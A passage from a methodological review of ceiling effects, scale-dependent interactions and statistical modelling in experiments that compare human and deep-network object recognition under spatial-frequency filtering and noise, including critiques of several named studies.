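*Electrophysiological Correlates of the Effect of Task Difficulty on Inhibition of Return* reports a similar pattern in real data from an attention experiment with 15 people. A cue at the target's location lowered accuracy by 0.5 points in an easy task (97.4% correct), 3.0 points in a medium one (86.7%) and 0.9 points in a hard one (74.6%). The inverse of Φ converts each accuracy to a z value on the probit scale. If the cue had shifted z equally in all three tasks, the 3-point drop in the medium task would imply drops of about 0.8 points in the easy task and 4.4 in the hard one. The ceiling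 can therefore explain most of why the effect was small in the easy task, but not why it was small in the hard one.

Converting accuracy to d′ does not correct for a ceiling effect. An observer with a d′ of 4 has a 63% chance of getting all 20 trials of a condition right, and a perfect score corresponds to an infinite d′. A common fix is to treat a perfect score as if the observer had made half an error. This gives a d′ of 3.9 after 20 trials but 5.7 after 240, so the estimate depends on the number of trials.

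### Which interactions survive a change of scale

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) made the general argument for memory research. In its example, people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, and accuracy falls further over that interval in one study condition than in the other. This difference doesn't establish that forgetting is faster in that condition, because psychologists care about accuracy only as a sign of something hidden, such as the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four curves that might relate quality to accuracy. When applied to the same data, two preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

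If all we know is that accuracy rises with the hidden quantity, we can trust only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions on one factor depends on the level of the other. In a design with two levels of each factor, a suitable change of scale can remove any other interaction.

Knowing more about the curve that relates accuracy to sensitivity allows more conclusions. Above chance, accuracy, Φ(d′/2), rises ever more slowly as sensitivity, d′, increases. Loftus showed that, for such curves, lines that spread apart towards higher accuracy must also spread apart in sensitivity. Lines that converge towards higher accuracy, as they do at a ceiling, support no conclusion about sensitivity. Lines that are parallel in accuracy cannot be parallel in sensitivity.

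Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, added a borderline type, in which one factor has an effect at one level of the other factor and none at another. Strictly, no change of scale can remove this pattern, but identifying it in practice requires showing that an effect is exactly zero, and a test at ceiling is much too weak for that. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found only four clear or probable crossovers.

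Designs with at least three levels of each factor allow a further test, which Loftus took from measurement theory. Suppose that the effects of rows r, q and p and columns a, b and c simply add up on some hidden scale. If cell rb scores at least as high as qc, and qa at least as high as pb, then

$$r+b\ge q+c,\qquad q+a\ge p+b$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q leaves r + a ≥ p + c, so cell ra must score at least as high as pc. In one of Loftus's examples, however, ra is 50% and pc is 55%, so no change of scale can remove the interaction, even though no lines cross. Three category levels and three frequency bands are just enough for this test. For a long time researchers had no statistical procedure for applying such rules to noisy data. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) aims to provide one.

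Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, considered two factors x and z that add up on the logistic scale, a close relative of the probit scale. The probability of a correct answer is σ(b₀ + b₁x + b₂z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For small t,

$$\sigma(t)\approx\frac12+\frac{t}{4}-\frac{t^3}{48}$$

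The cubed part contains the term −b₀b₁b₂xz/8, which appears as an interaction in an ordinary linear model. This term is zero when b₀ = 0, that is, when average accuracy is 50%. Chance is 50% in a two-choice task, so observers who perform above chance have a positive b₀.

Domingue and colleagues then simulated data with no interaction. When b₁ and b₂ were both 1 and average accuracy was above 75%, the linear model produced false interactions too often at every sample size from 250 to 1,000. The error rate rose with sample size because the spurious interaction was estimated more precisely. Logistic regression kept the rate at the intended 5%.

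### A null result at 94% correct

The absence of an effect is hard to interpret when accuracy is near ceiling, as it was in an experiment reported in *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* (Dima, Perry and Singh, 2018). The study was mainly about brain responses, but 14 people also categorised the pictures. In one task they distinguished natural scenes, such as forests, from urban ones, such as office buildings. The scenes were unfiltered, low-pass (with a cut-off at about 26 cycles per image) or high-pass (about 52). Mean accuracy was 94.5%, and the averages for all conditions in this task and a second one were between 90.5% and 98.5%. Filtering had no significant effect on accuracy in the natural–urban task (F = 0.15, p = 0.83).

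This could mean that coarse and fine detail are equally useful for telling forests from offices, or that the test missed a moderate difference. An unbiased observer who is 94.5% correct has a d′ of about 3.2. Reducing d′ by 0.5 would lower accuracy by only 3.4 points, slightly less than the task's standard deviation of 3.6 points. At 75% correct, the same reduction would lower accuracy by 8.6 points.

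Reaction times in the same task do suggest a difference, because people were slower with low-pass scenes than with high-pass ones (p = 0.009). They may have kept their accuracy up by taking longer.

In the second task, people had to tell scenes from scrambled pictures. They averaged 95.3% correct but were significantly less accurate with low-pass pictures, so some differences can still be detected when accuracy is high. Before testing for differences, Dima and colleagues applied an arcsine transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. This makes the spread of scores more even across conditions, but it cannot recover information about difficulty when people make hardly any errors. The data support Dima and colleagues' conclusion that the scenes remained highly recognisable after filtering, but would not support the stronger claim that the two bands are equally useful.

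### Ways to avoid the ceiling

Adding noise is an easy way to lower accuracy, but noise has spatial frequencies of its own. White noise hides fine detail first, so it can create an interaction between noise level and frequency band. Phase noise breaks up edges, so it may reduce accuracy most for observers who rely on outlines. If a network was trained only on clean photographs, its errors may reflect a lack of training on noisy pictures as well as a loss of information.

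Shortening the exposure makes the task harder without changing the picture, but it also reduces the brain's use of feedback. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) describes an experiment that used 300 ms exposures and a mask to reduce this feedback. Short exposures also shift contrast sensitivity towards lower frequencies, which is a problem in a study of frequency bands. Most networks have no exposure time, so shortening it would make the task harder only for people.

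Using harder categories can keep accuracy below ceiling without noise or time pressure, but it changes which frequencies are useful. Ashtiani and colleagues could not have used this remedy as a control, because category level was one of the factors they were studying. A milder remedy is to offer more answers. Moving from two choices to sixteen lowers the guessing rate without altering the picture, although people then have to keep more categories in mind.

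An adaptive procedure adjusts the degradation for each observer. For example, the computer may add noise after three correct answers in a row and reduce it after any error. The noise level settles where the probability of three correct answers in a row is 0.5, so p³ = 0.5 and accuracy, p, is about 79%. The experimenter then compares thresholds, the noise levels that produce this accuracy, so every condition is equally far from the ceiling.

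Comparisons between thresholds also depend on the scale. Increasing the noise level from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.4 are equal steps as ratios but not as differences. If two observers' psychometric functions have different slopes, how the observers rank may also depend on whether the criterion is 60% or 80%. Adaptive experiments show differently degraded pictures to observers with different thresholds, so they are poorly suited to checking whether people and models fail on the same images.

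For a comparison with models, a fixed range of noise levels is probably the best choice, as long as it takes accuracy from near-perfect to near-chance. Everyone can see the same pictures, and the experimenter can fit thresholds afterwards. The main drawback is that on many trials observers are either almost always right or close to guessing.

### The noise control of Ashtiani and colleagues

To rule out a ceiling effect, Ashtiani and colleagues relied on the lack of a significant interaction between noise and category level, and concluded that noise "has no effect on the accuracy trend over the categorization levels". A non-significant interaction is weak evidence of no effect, and they report neither an F nor a p value for it.

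Even if accuracy had fallen by the same amount at every category level, sensitivity (d′) would have fallen by different amounts. If noise lowered superordinate accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1% and subordinate accuracy from 84.1% to 70.5%, a drop of 13.6 points in each case, d′ would fall by 2.0 in the superordinate task but only 0.9 in the subordinate one. Loftus described this case, in which parallel lines in accuracy imply an interaction on the underlying scale.

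The most relevant test of whether a ceiling shaped the central result, the interaction between frequency band and category level, is whether that interaction changed with noise. This three-way interaction is more relevant than the interaction between noise and category level. Ashtiani and colleagues write that all the remaining effects and interactions were significant, but the values they list don't include the three-way interaction. The central pattern did change with noise if their statement covers this interaction, but if they never tested it, the paper lacks the most relevant check for a ceiling effect.

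The reported error degrees of freedom, 108 and 540, are another concern. Degrees of freedom reflect how many separate pieces of information a test has, and an ordinary ANOVA with k cells and n values in each has k(n − 1) of them for its error term. The reported figures therefore match 12 and 60 cells with ten independent values each. But each cell had 40 or 20 observers, and the values were not independent, because each person who saw filtered pictures saw all three bands, and each person who saw noisy pictures saw all four non-zero noise levels.

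Treating repeated scores from one person as if they came from different people makes comparisons between groups of people, such as the category levels, look more certain than they are, because the test counts each person several times. It usually makes comparisons within people, such as those between bands or noise levels, look less certain, because general differences in accuracy between people stay in the error term. The interaction between band and category level depends on changes within people, so the analysis probably understated the evidence for it. For the same reason, the lack of an interaction between noise and category level is even weaker evidence that noise affects the category levels equally.

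Dima and colleagues used the standard alternative, a repeated-measures ANOVA. With 14 people and three versions of each picture, this test has 2 and 26 degrees of freedom. In the natural–urban task, they reduced these to 1.78 and 23.09 to allow for unequal variation between the versions.

The number of trials also limits what Ashtiani and colleagues could detect. Reducing the standard error of one observer's score from 9 points to 3 would take 178 trials per combination of band and noise, instead of 20. Averaging over observers reduces the error a great deal, but an interaction is a difference between differences, so its estimate is still uncertain. One such interaction is whether the drop in accuracy from 20% to 50% noise in the filtered pictures, averaged over the three bands, differs between the superordinate and subordinate tasks. If accuracy is around 80%, chance alone gives this comparison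 a standard error of 2 points. The drops would have to differ by 5.6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and individual variation in tolerance for noise would raise that figure.

The direction of the trends for noisy pictures provides some useful evidence. A ceiling can flatten the superordinate line, but it cannot make superordinate accuracy fall from the low band to the high band while accuracy at the finer levels rises. Ashtiani and colleagues report this pattern even at 50% noise, when people made more errors. The pattern is a crossover, so no change of scale could remove it. On clean pictures the superordinate fall was not significant, which makes the interaction there borderline in the terms of Wagenmakers and colleagues. Ashtiani and colleagues report no separate test of the fall for noisy pictures. Such a test would do more to rule out a ceiling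 effect than the interaction between noise and level.

The interaction in the reaction times is more sensitive to a change of scale, because the trends did not cross over. Transforming the times might remove the interaction entirely, despite its F of 61.9.

### Modelling single trials

A better analysis starts with single trials instead of percentages. Each answer is right or wrong, and a mixed model relates the probability of a right answer to the condition, the observer and the picture. For a two-choice task with clean and degraded pictures, a probit version is

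$$\Phi^{-1}(P)=\beta_0+\beta_1C+\beta_2M+\beta_3CM+(u_0+u_1C)+(w_0+w_1C+w_2M)$$

Here C is 1 for a degraded picture and 0 for a clean one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The β terms are average effects. The u terms are random effects for the observer, which allow people to differ in general accuracy and in how much degradation affects them. The w terms are random effects for the picture, which allow pictures to differ in general difficulty and in how much degradation affects them, and also allow a picture to be hard for people but easy for models. If observers are unbiased, doubling any β gives the effect in units of d′.

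The random effects for pictures matter because the photographs are also a sample. Ten duck photographs may include two in which the beak is hidden, and a result that depends on those two may not hold for other duck photographs. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) argued for including random effects for both people and items in language experiments, where each participant also responds to the same words.

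Some recent vision studies use logistic mixed models. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used one to compare people's accuracy on nine types of image, with random effects for participants and image categories, followed by eight planned comparisons. It had only random intercepts, so the model treated differences between image types as the same for every participant.

The formula needs changes in some designs. With sixteen choices, people who see nothing still score 6.25%, so the curve should level off there rather than at zero. If observers favour one answer, their accuracy understates their sensitivity. With a d′ of 2, moving the dividing line between two categories by 0.5 lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 81.2%, though the observer can still tell the categories apart equally well. For such observers, the analysis should predict the answer given from the true category, with separate terms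 for bias and sensitivity.

Some evidence favours ANOVA over logistic models. In 2023, Wang, Tymchyk and Singmann pointed out in *Type I error rates for ANOVA, GLM, and GLMM for binary outcomes* that simulations which generate data from a logistic model risk favouring logistic analysis. The same objection applies to the binary simulations by Domingue and colleagues. Wang and colleagues simulated two groups of 30 people, using both a logistic model and a model of how decisions unfold over time. ANOVA had the best false-positive rates overall. Logistic regression without observer effects had far too many false positives at 100 trials per person, while mixed models had acceptable rates.

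Wang and colleagues compared two groups on a single factor, so they did not test whether a curved scale creates false interactions. The argument for a probit or logistic scale still applies to a factorial design, but leaving out the observer effects could do more harm than choosing ANOVA. It makes sense to report both analyses. The two gave highly consistent results in *Contrast Negation and Texture Synthesis Differentially Disrupt Natural Texture Appearance*. If they disagree about an interaction, that suggests the result depends on the scale.

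Researchers need to choose the scale for reaction times just as carefully. If degradation slows one response from 400 to 450 ms and another from 600 to 675 ms, the effects differ in milliseconds, but both are increases of 12.5%. An interaction would therefore appear in the raw times but not in their logarithms. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that, in a standard model of decisions, going from 300 to 350 ms reflects a much larger change in the quality of evidence than going from 600 to 650 ms. Researchers should justify the scale with an account of how responses arise, preferably before seeing the data.

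To argue that two patterns are the same, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Usually, the researcher sets a margin, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter, and runs two one-sided tests to check that the true difference is neither above the margin nor below its negative. This requires the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between those two limits. Dima and colleagues tested their images this way, with a margin of 0.1 for the difference between two average correlations. The interval ran from −0.0025 to 0.063, and they concluded that pictures were as similar across categories as within them. They did not apply the same test to people's accuracy in the different frequency bands. For the noise control of Ashtiani and colleagues, a suitable margin might be 0.2 units of d′, though it has to be based on the research question and not on the data.

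Whether people and models differ has to be tested directly, which in the formula means testing β₃. A significant effect in people but not in a model does not show that they differ, because one result may fall just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside. A 2011 audit by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, discussed in Scientifically Sound's *Confused interactions* (2019), found this mistake in leading journals. Two significant effects do not establish agreement either. Ashtiani and colleagues found an interaction between band and level in people and in both models, but they analysed each separately, so we cannot tell from the F values whether the interactions were the same size.

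A related problem arises in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), which removed features such as colour from pictures and compared people with a ResNet50 network. Separate t-tests showed a significant difference in accuracy between people and the network in every condition, but the tests would give the same result if people were just more accurate throughout. Testing whether removing colour affects people and the network differently requires comparing how much accuracy changes for each.

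### What counts as an observer

The t-tests in that comparison had four observations per group. Four people are a small sample of humanity, but it is less clear what counts as a sample of models. Running a trained network twice on the same pictures normally gives identical answers, so the second run adds no information. Training it again from a different random start gives different answers, but the two networks still have the same design and training photographs.

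Ashtiani and colleagues averaged ten runs of each of their models and reported the same degrees of freedom as for people. The runs could differ partly because both models drew random patches from the training pictures. A hundred runs would have given a more precise average accuracy for each model, but no information about other models. Because F is calculated by dividing by the spread within conditions, a modest effect can produce a huge F when the runs are closely matched. The F of 93.2 for Model I, compared with 10.5 for people, is therefore not evidence that frequency affected the model more.

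The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about one particular network, the network is fixed and the uncertainty comes from the sample of pictures. A claim about an architecture requires training it several times, and a claim about "deep networks" requires many architectures and training sets. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) went much further than most studies, comparing 50 people with 505 networks from one public library and 23 from another. These 528 networks are not independent, because many networks in such libraries share designs and training data. An analysis can group related networks, as a medical study might group patients from the same hospital.

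Many papers skip these issues by averaging accuracy within each condition and correlating the human averages with those of a model. With only a dozen conditions, such as three category levels by four filter settings, such a correlation is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.8 across 12 independent points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.94, and the conditions are not independent, since the same people and photographs contribute to several of them.

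A high correlation is also easy to obtain, because almost any observer does worse as noise increases. Including both clean and very noisy pictures will produce one even between observers with little else in common. Correlation ignores the size of the effect, too. If people score 95, 85, 75 and 65% at four noise levels, and a model scores 70, 65, 60 and 55%, the correlation is 1, even though people lose 30 points and the model loses 15. Whether noise affects people more again depends on the scale. In a two-choice task, d′ would fall by 2.5 for people and 0.8 for the model.

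## How much filtering and noise people and networks tolerate

To compare how much degradation people and networks tolerate, researchers fit a curve to each observer's accuracy and find the level of degradation at which it falls to a fixed score. On such measures, people tolerated more degradation than the standard networks of the 2010s, often much more. Some newer models now do better than people.

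### Fitting a curve and reading off a threshold

The fitted curve is a psychometric function, and a common choice is the Weibull function:

$$P(x)=\gamma+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\left(1-e^{-(x/\alpha)^{\beta}}\right)$$

P is the proportion of correct answers, and x is a measure of the usable information in the picture, such as the cut-off of a low-pass filter. The guessing rate γ is 0.5 in a two-choice task. The lapse rate λ is the shortfall from 100% on the clearest pictures, which comes from slips such as pressing the wrong key. The curve's position depends on α and its steepness on β.

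A fitting program searches for the values of α, β and often λ that make the observed answers most probable. If k of n answers are right at some level, that level adds k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P) to the total that the program maximises. Fixing λ at zero is risky because a steep curve then gives a mistake on a very easy picture almost no probability, so a single such mistake makes the program flatten the whole curve.

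Solving the formula for x gives the threshold for any chosen accuracy p:

$$x_p=\alpha\left[-\ln\left(1-\frac{p-\gamma}{1-\gamma-\lambda}\right)\right]^{1/\beta}$$

With γ = 0.5, λ = 0.02, α = 10 cycles per image and β = 2, accuracy is 61% at a cut-off of 5 cycles per image, 80% at 10 and 97% at 20. The 80% threshold is 9.9 cycles per image.

A bootstrap estimates how precise the threshold is. In each round, the computer uses the fitted curve to simulate a new right or wrong answer for every trial, fits a new curve to those answers and records its threshold. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds form the confidence interval. This interval covers chance variation between trials, but not differences between people unless the simulation also draws a new sample of people each time.

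Thresholds can distinguish two observers who both score 98% on mildly blurred pictures, because their accuracy may fall to 80% at different amounts of blur. The method fails if an observer scores below 80% even on clear pictures. It is also unreliable if the threshold lies outside the tested range, where the shape of the curve is a guess.

A threshold also discards most of the data. Two observers in a two-choice task can have the same 80% threshold of 10 cycles per image, with no lapses, even if one has β = 1 and the other β = 4. At a cut-off of 5 cycles per image, the first scores 68% and the second 53%. At 20, the first scores 92% and the second nearly 100%. The threshold also omits which pictures each observer got wrong and what they mistook them for.

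### Twelve degradations, three networks

Geirhos and colleagues ran the largest early comparison, with 82,880 human trials across twelve experiments, most of which had five or six participants. They compared full accuracy curves instead of thresholds. They tested VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, which were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Manipulation | Result |
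|---|---|
| Greyscale; opponent colours | People and networks similar |
| Low contrast; equalised power spectrum; phase noise | People slightly better |
| Uniform noise; low-pass; high-pass; rotation; three kinds of "eidolon" | People better by a larger margin |

Eidolons are pictures with their local structure displaced by a controlled amount, so that they seem to dissolve.

The networks' wrong answers were also concentrated in a few categories. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 4 bits when an observer uses all 16 categories equally often and 0 when every answer is the same. People's entropy stayed near 4 bits, while the networks' entropy fell as the pictures got worse. ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle in strong uniform noise, and a dog or a bird in phase noise. Adding up the probabilities of a hundred dog breeds may have contributed to the "dog" answers,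 but Geirhos and colleagues found that the number of labels per category did not fully explain the biases.

The researchers then trained copies of a smaller network, ResNet-50, from scratch on degraded pictures. A copy trained only on uniform noise reached 80.3% accuracy at a noise level where people reached 45.6%. The same copy scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is chance level, and only 8.1% on clear colour pictures. A copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 79.4% on that noise and 10.2% on uniform noise.

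Training on more kinds of picture did not solve the problem. Copies of the network trained on eight kinds at once did well on all eight, but scored only 11.0% when the ninth, unseen kind was uniform noise and 13.6% when it was salt-and-pepper noise, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. These results rule out the idea that the architecture could not cope with noise. They leave open whether people generalise better because of how the visual system is built or because of a lifetime of varied experience. Later work with other training noise gave more encouraging results.

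A year earlier, in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam showed eight people blurred and noisy pictures for 100 ms. People did much better than three networks trained on clean pictures. Further training the networks on blur or noise closed most of the gap, except on the most degraded pictures.

The test procedure probably favoured people somewhat. Each picture appeared first at its most distorted, then at gradually milder levels until the observer named it correctly, and a correct answer counted for all milder levels too. Someone making a new random guess among eight categories each time would have a 49% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. At high distortion, the networks trained on clean pictures tended to give the same answer every time, and a network that does this gains nothing from extra attempts.

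### Thresholds for animals and vehicles

De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) fitted Weibull curves in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*. Fourteen people and four networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201) decided whether each of 576 colour photographs showed an animal or a vehicle. The pictures were low-pass filtered, high-pass filtered or phase-scrambled. People saw each picture once, for 800 ms and without a mask, at one of four degradation levels. Each combination of degradation type and level had 48 trials per person, or 672 across the group. The networks processed every picture at 15 levels of each type.

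The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, and De Cesarei and colleagues briefly retrained them on 3,130 undegraded pictures of animals and vehicles. They repeated this ten times per network and averaged the results. Unlike the models of Ashtiani and colleagues, these networks were not trained on the degradations used to test them.

The paper gives no unit for its filter thresholds, but they only make sense as base-2 logarithms of cycles per image. The human low-pass threshold of 3.43 converts to 2^3.43, or 10.8 cycles per image, which falls between the second and third filter levels. If 3.43 were a plain frequency, it would be below the cutoff of the harshest filter people saw, 5.66 cycles per image. The high-pass threshold of 6.02 converts to 65, close to a tested level of 60. The table below gives the converted thresholds for 80% accuracy, along with the results for "whitened"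 pictures, which are explained in the next part.

| Observer | Low-pass | Low-pass, whitened | High-pass | High-pass, whitened | Phase scrambling | Phase scrambling, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8 | – | 65 | – | 58% | – |
| VGG-16 | 20.8 | 25 | 14.2 | 36 | 37% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 20.1 | 34 | 11.2 | 38 | 42% | 39% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.6 | 24 | 13.3 | 38 | 43% | 42% |
| AlexNet | 34.8 | 83 | 10.9 | 22 | 34% | 29% |

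A lower number is better for low-pass pictures, because it means the observer copes with less detail. A higher number is better in the other columns. People did best in every column. On low-pass pictures, the networks needed 0.7 to 1.7 octaves more detail than people did. On high-pass pictures, they needed coarse structure at frequencies 2.2 to 2.6 octaves lower than people did.

These cut-offs are not comparable with those of Gaussian filters, because De Cesarei and colleagues report the frequency at which the filter has removed everything, and the fading starts three octaves earlier. At the human low-pass threshold, components above about 1.3 cycles per image were already fading and nothing above 10.8 remained, but people could still tell animals from vehicles four times out of five. Ashtiani and colleagues' "low" band still passed half the amplitude at 44 cycles per image and, unsurprisingly,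 people were close to perfect on their similar task of telling animals from cars.

The bootstrap intervals understate the uncertainty in the human thresholds. People saw phase scrambling at 40, 60, 65 and 70%, so there are no data between 40 and 60%, where the threshold of 58% falls, and its interval (53 to 60%) extends further below it than above. The 800 ms exposure also left time for eye movements and for feedback within the visual system, neither of which these networks have. This may be one reason why De Cesarei and colleagues found a clear human advantage for scrambled phases, whereas Geirhos and colleagues, who used 200 ms and a mask, found only a small one for phase noise. The two studies also used different methods to disturb phase.

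### Whitening

The networks' difficulty with high-pass pictures might have come from their design, since each layer pools information over a larger area than the one before and could lose fine detail. De Cesarei and colleagues instead suspected that the cause was how faint fine detail is in photographs. The retina and the next stage of the visual pathway are thought to compensate for this faintness by amplifying high frequencies. Doing the same to a picture is called whitening, because the result has a flat spectrum, like white noise.

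De Cesarei and colleagues whitened the pictures for both the brief retraining and the test. The average gap between networks and people shrank from 2.4 octaves to 1.0 on high-pass pictures but grew from 1.1 to 1.7 on low-pass ones. Results for phase-scrambled pictures changed little, so a general change in difficulty does not explain these shifts. For AlexNet, the loss on low-pass pictures outweighed the gain on high-pass ones.

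The design of these networks therefore does not prevent them from using fine detail, but the result does not establish that whitening made them process pictures as people do. A whitened photograph looks like a high-pass one, with prominent edges and weak shading, so retraining on whitened photographs exposes a network to images that resemble those in the high-pass test more than those in the low-pass test. That alone would predict better high-pass performance, worse low-pass performance and little change on phase-scrambled pictures, since whitening does not alter phase. Training networks entirely on whitened pictures, then testing them on both whitened and ordinary ones, would help to separate this explanation from a shift towards human-like processing.

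### Did they agree on individual pictures?

De Cesarei and colleagues also checked whether people and networks got the same pictures right. They divided the observed agreement by the agreement expected by chance given each observer's accuracy, so a ratio of 1 means chance-level agreement. If two observers are each right 75% of the time, they should agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of pictures by chance.

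Agreement between people and each of the four networks was above chance at the two most degraded levels of the low-pass and phase-scrambled pictures. On high-pass pictures with a cut-off of 60 cycles per image, the second mildest level, people and networks disagreed more than expected by chance. Whitening removed that disagreement. The paper's discussion once places the agreement on phase-scrambled pictures at the two *least* degraded levels, probably by mistake, since this contradicts the results, the general discussion and the statement that the mildest level showed no departure from chance.

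Where the agreement appears depends partly on how it is measured. When both observers are 95% correct, the ratio cannot exceed 1.1 even if they make identical errors. When both are 60% correct, it can reach 1.9. Agreement is therefore much easier to detect on badly degraded pictures.

Shared guessing habits can also raise the ratio. If a person and a network can make out nothing and each answers "animal" 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pictures instead of the 50% expected from their accuracies, giving a ratio of 1.36. The networks were probably close to guessing at the two harshest levels of phase scrambling, so agreement at those levels is weak evidence that they used the same information as people. Error consistency (κ) is the more common measure of this agreement.

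### Critical-band masking

Subramanian and colleagues used critical-band masking, a method from hearing research, to find out which frequencies an observer relies on when the whole spectrum is available. They added noise to one octave at a time and measured how much was needed to reduce accuracy to 50% in a 16-choice task.

Noise of a given strength disturbs each of the seven octave-wide bands in about the same proportion, because every octave of a natural picture contains about the same total contrast. Power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, but the number of gratings in an octave grows as f².

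Subramanian and colleagues then turned the seven thresholds into a single curve:

1. They gave each threshold a score from 0 to 4. A threshold of 0.02, the weakest noise, scored 4, and 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 scored 3, 2 and 1. If even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%, the score was 0.
2. They numbered the bands from 0 to 6 and fitted a bell curve to the scores, with height A, centre μ and spread σ.
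3. They calculated the bandwidth, which is the width of the curve at half its height, as 2σ√(ln 4) octaves. The centre frequency is 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image, and the peak noise sensitivity is 2^(A−4).

The bandwidth was 1.00 octave for the average of 14 people. It ranged across the 76 networks from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at very low or very high frequencies hardly affected people but impaired the networks. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that people recognise objects through the same narrow "channel" that earlier studies found for letters and gratings, and that networks use a channel at least twice as wide.

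### How firm is the one-octave figure?

The noise strengths were coarsely spaced, each double the one before, and the scoring reduced every threshold to one of five values. Each network was also tested on only about 31 pictures per condition. If its true accuracy in a condition was 50%, the measured accuracy had a standard error of 9 percentage points, enough to move a threshold by a step.

The curve fit is a further problem for the human result. A bell curve one octave wide falls to a sixteenth of its height one octave from its centre, so at most two of the seven bands can rise above a tenth of the peak. One or two raised points are too few to determine the curve's height, centre and spread. The noise bands were also an octave wide, so a result of 1.00 octave is close to the narrowest width the method can resolve.

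The scoring also makes the measured bandwidth depend on overall tolerance of noise. For example, two observers' thresholds might both double with each octave away from the centre, but start at 0.08 for the first observer and 0.02 for the second. The first would score 2, 1 and 0 at distances of zero, one and two octaves, while the second would score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 at distances of zero to four octaves. At half height, the first curve would be two octaves wide and the second four, even though the observers have the same frequency preferences and differ only in that the second tolerates a quarter as much noise in every band. Many of the networks were probably less tolerant of noise than people, so this may explain some of the difference in width. A fixed criterion of 50% has a similar effect, because a network that gets only 60% of the noise-free pictures right reaches it after losing just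 10 percentage points.

A later analysis avoids both problems. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, fitted a model to the same 14 people's answers. They defined the threshold as the noise that cuts an observer's accuracy to half its noise-free level, and the bandwidth as the range of frequencies over which threshold power is at most twice its minimum. By that definition, the two imaginary observers would have equal bandwidths. The human bandwidth was 1.5 octaves.

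The 2023 paper also places the human peak higher, at around 28 to 56 cycles per image, compared with about 14 to 19 in the new analysis. A band 1.5 octaves wide centred on 19 runs from 11 to 32, which barely reaches the range that other researchers have since adopted as the "human channel". For networks, the 2026 paper still cites a width of about four octaves from the older analysis, so its comparison between people and networks mixes two definitions.

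The width of the band also depends on the pictures. Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024) report in a conference abstract, *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, that removing the background widened the median human band from 1 octave to about 1.5. People may use frequency to separate an object from its background, and may use more of the spectrum when there is no background. This fits poorly with the idea of a fixed channel for all kinds of recognition.

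*Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026), a conference abstract, reports bands averaging about two octaves for 18 networks on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. That is only slightly wider than the 1.5 octaves for people, but the tasks and methods of analysis differ too much for a direct comparison. The safest conclusion is that many networks of the period were vulnerable to noise at frequencies where people barely noticed it, though how many times wider the networks' bands were is uncertain.

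A wide band is not necessarily a defect either. Peiris and colleagues also tested ideal observers, which relied most on the lowest frequencies and less and less on higher ones, without the drop at the low end that networks show. The networks were therefore ignoring useful coarse information. The networks' efficiency in white noise was about 0.00007, so an ideal observer could do the same task with roughly one fourteen-thousandth of the signal energy. Part of this gap may come from the ideal observers' exact knowledge of the possible pictures, which no person or network has.

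### Shape bias

Subramanian and colleagues also asked whether bandwidth could explain shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its outline instead of its surface. The standard test uses 1,200 "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is measured as the fraction of answers matching either the shape or the texture that match the shape.

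People have a shape bias of 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the report. Most of the 76 networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but vision transformers and large networks trained on more data scored higher. Wolff and colleagues criticise the measure for ignoring answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A model that classifies 120 of the 1,200 pictures by shape, 30 by texture and the other 1,050 as something unrelated has a shape bias of 0.8, although it recognised the shape in only 10% of the pictures.

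Networks with a narrower frequency band tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias, and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity together explained 51%. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that differences in frequency use may explain the difference in shape bias.

The correlation does not establish this, because transformers and networks with very large training sets differ from the rest in many ways, any of which could affect both measures. The bandwidth score also partly reflects overall noise tolerance, so the correlation could mean that networks that tolerate noise better are more shape-biased, whatever frequencies they use. Wolff and colleagues provide better evidence that frequency matters to shape bias in general. They found that blurring the test pictures steadily raised the shape bias of a CLIP-type model from an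 initial 0.60, without any change to the model.

Subramanian and colleagues propose that narrower bands might improve networks' adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand small computed alterations. But when they used adversarial training to make ResNet-50 more robust, its band grew wider. Shao and colleagues later tested the proposal by training networks to rely on the range from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and the networks became less robust. If the human band is really centred at 14 to 19, however, they trained the networks to rely on the wrong frequencies, and nobody has yet tested the revised band in this way.

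### Why filtering and masking can disagree

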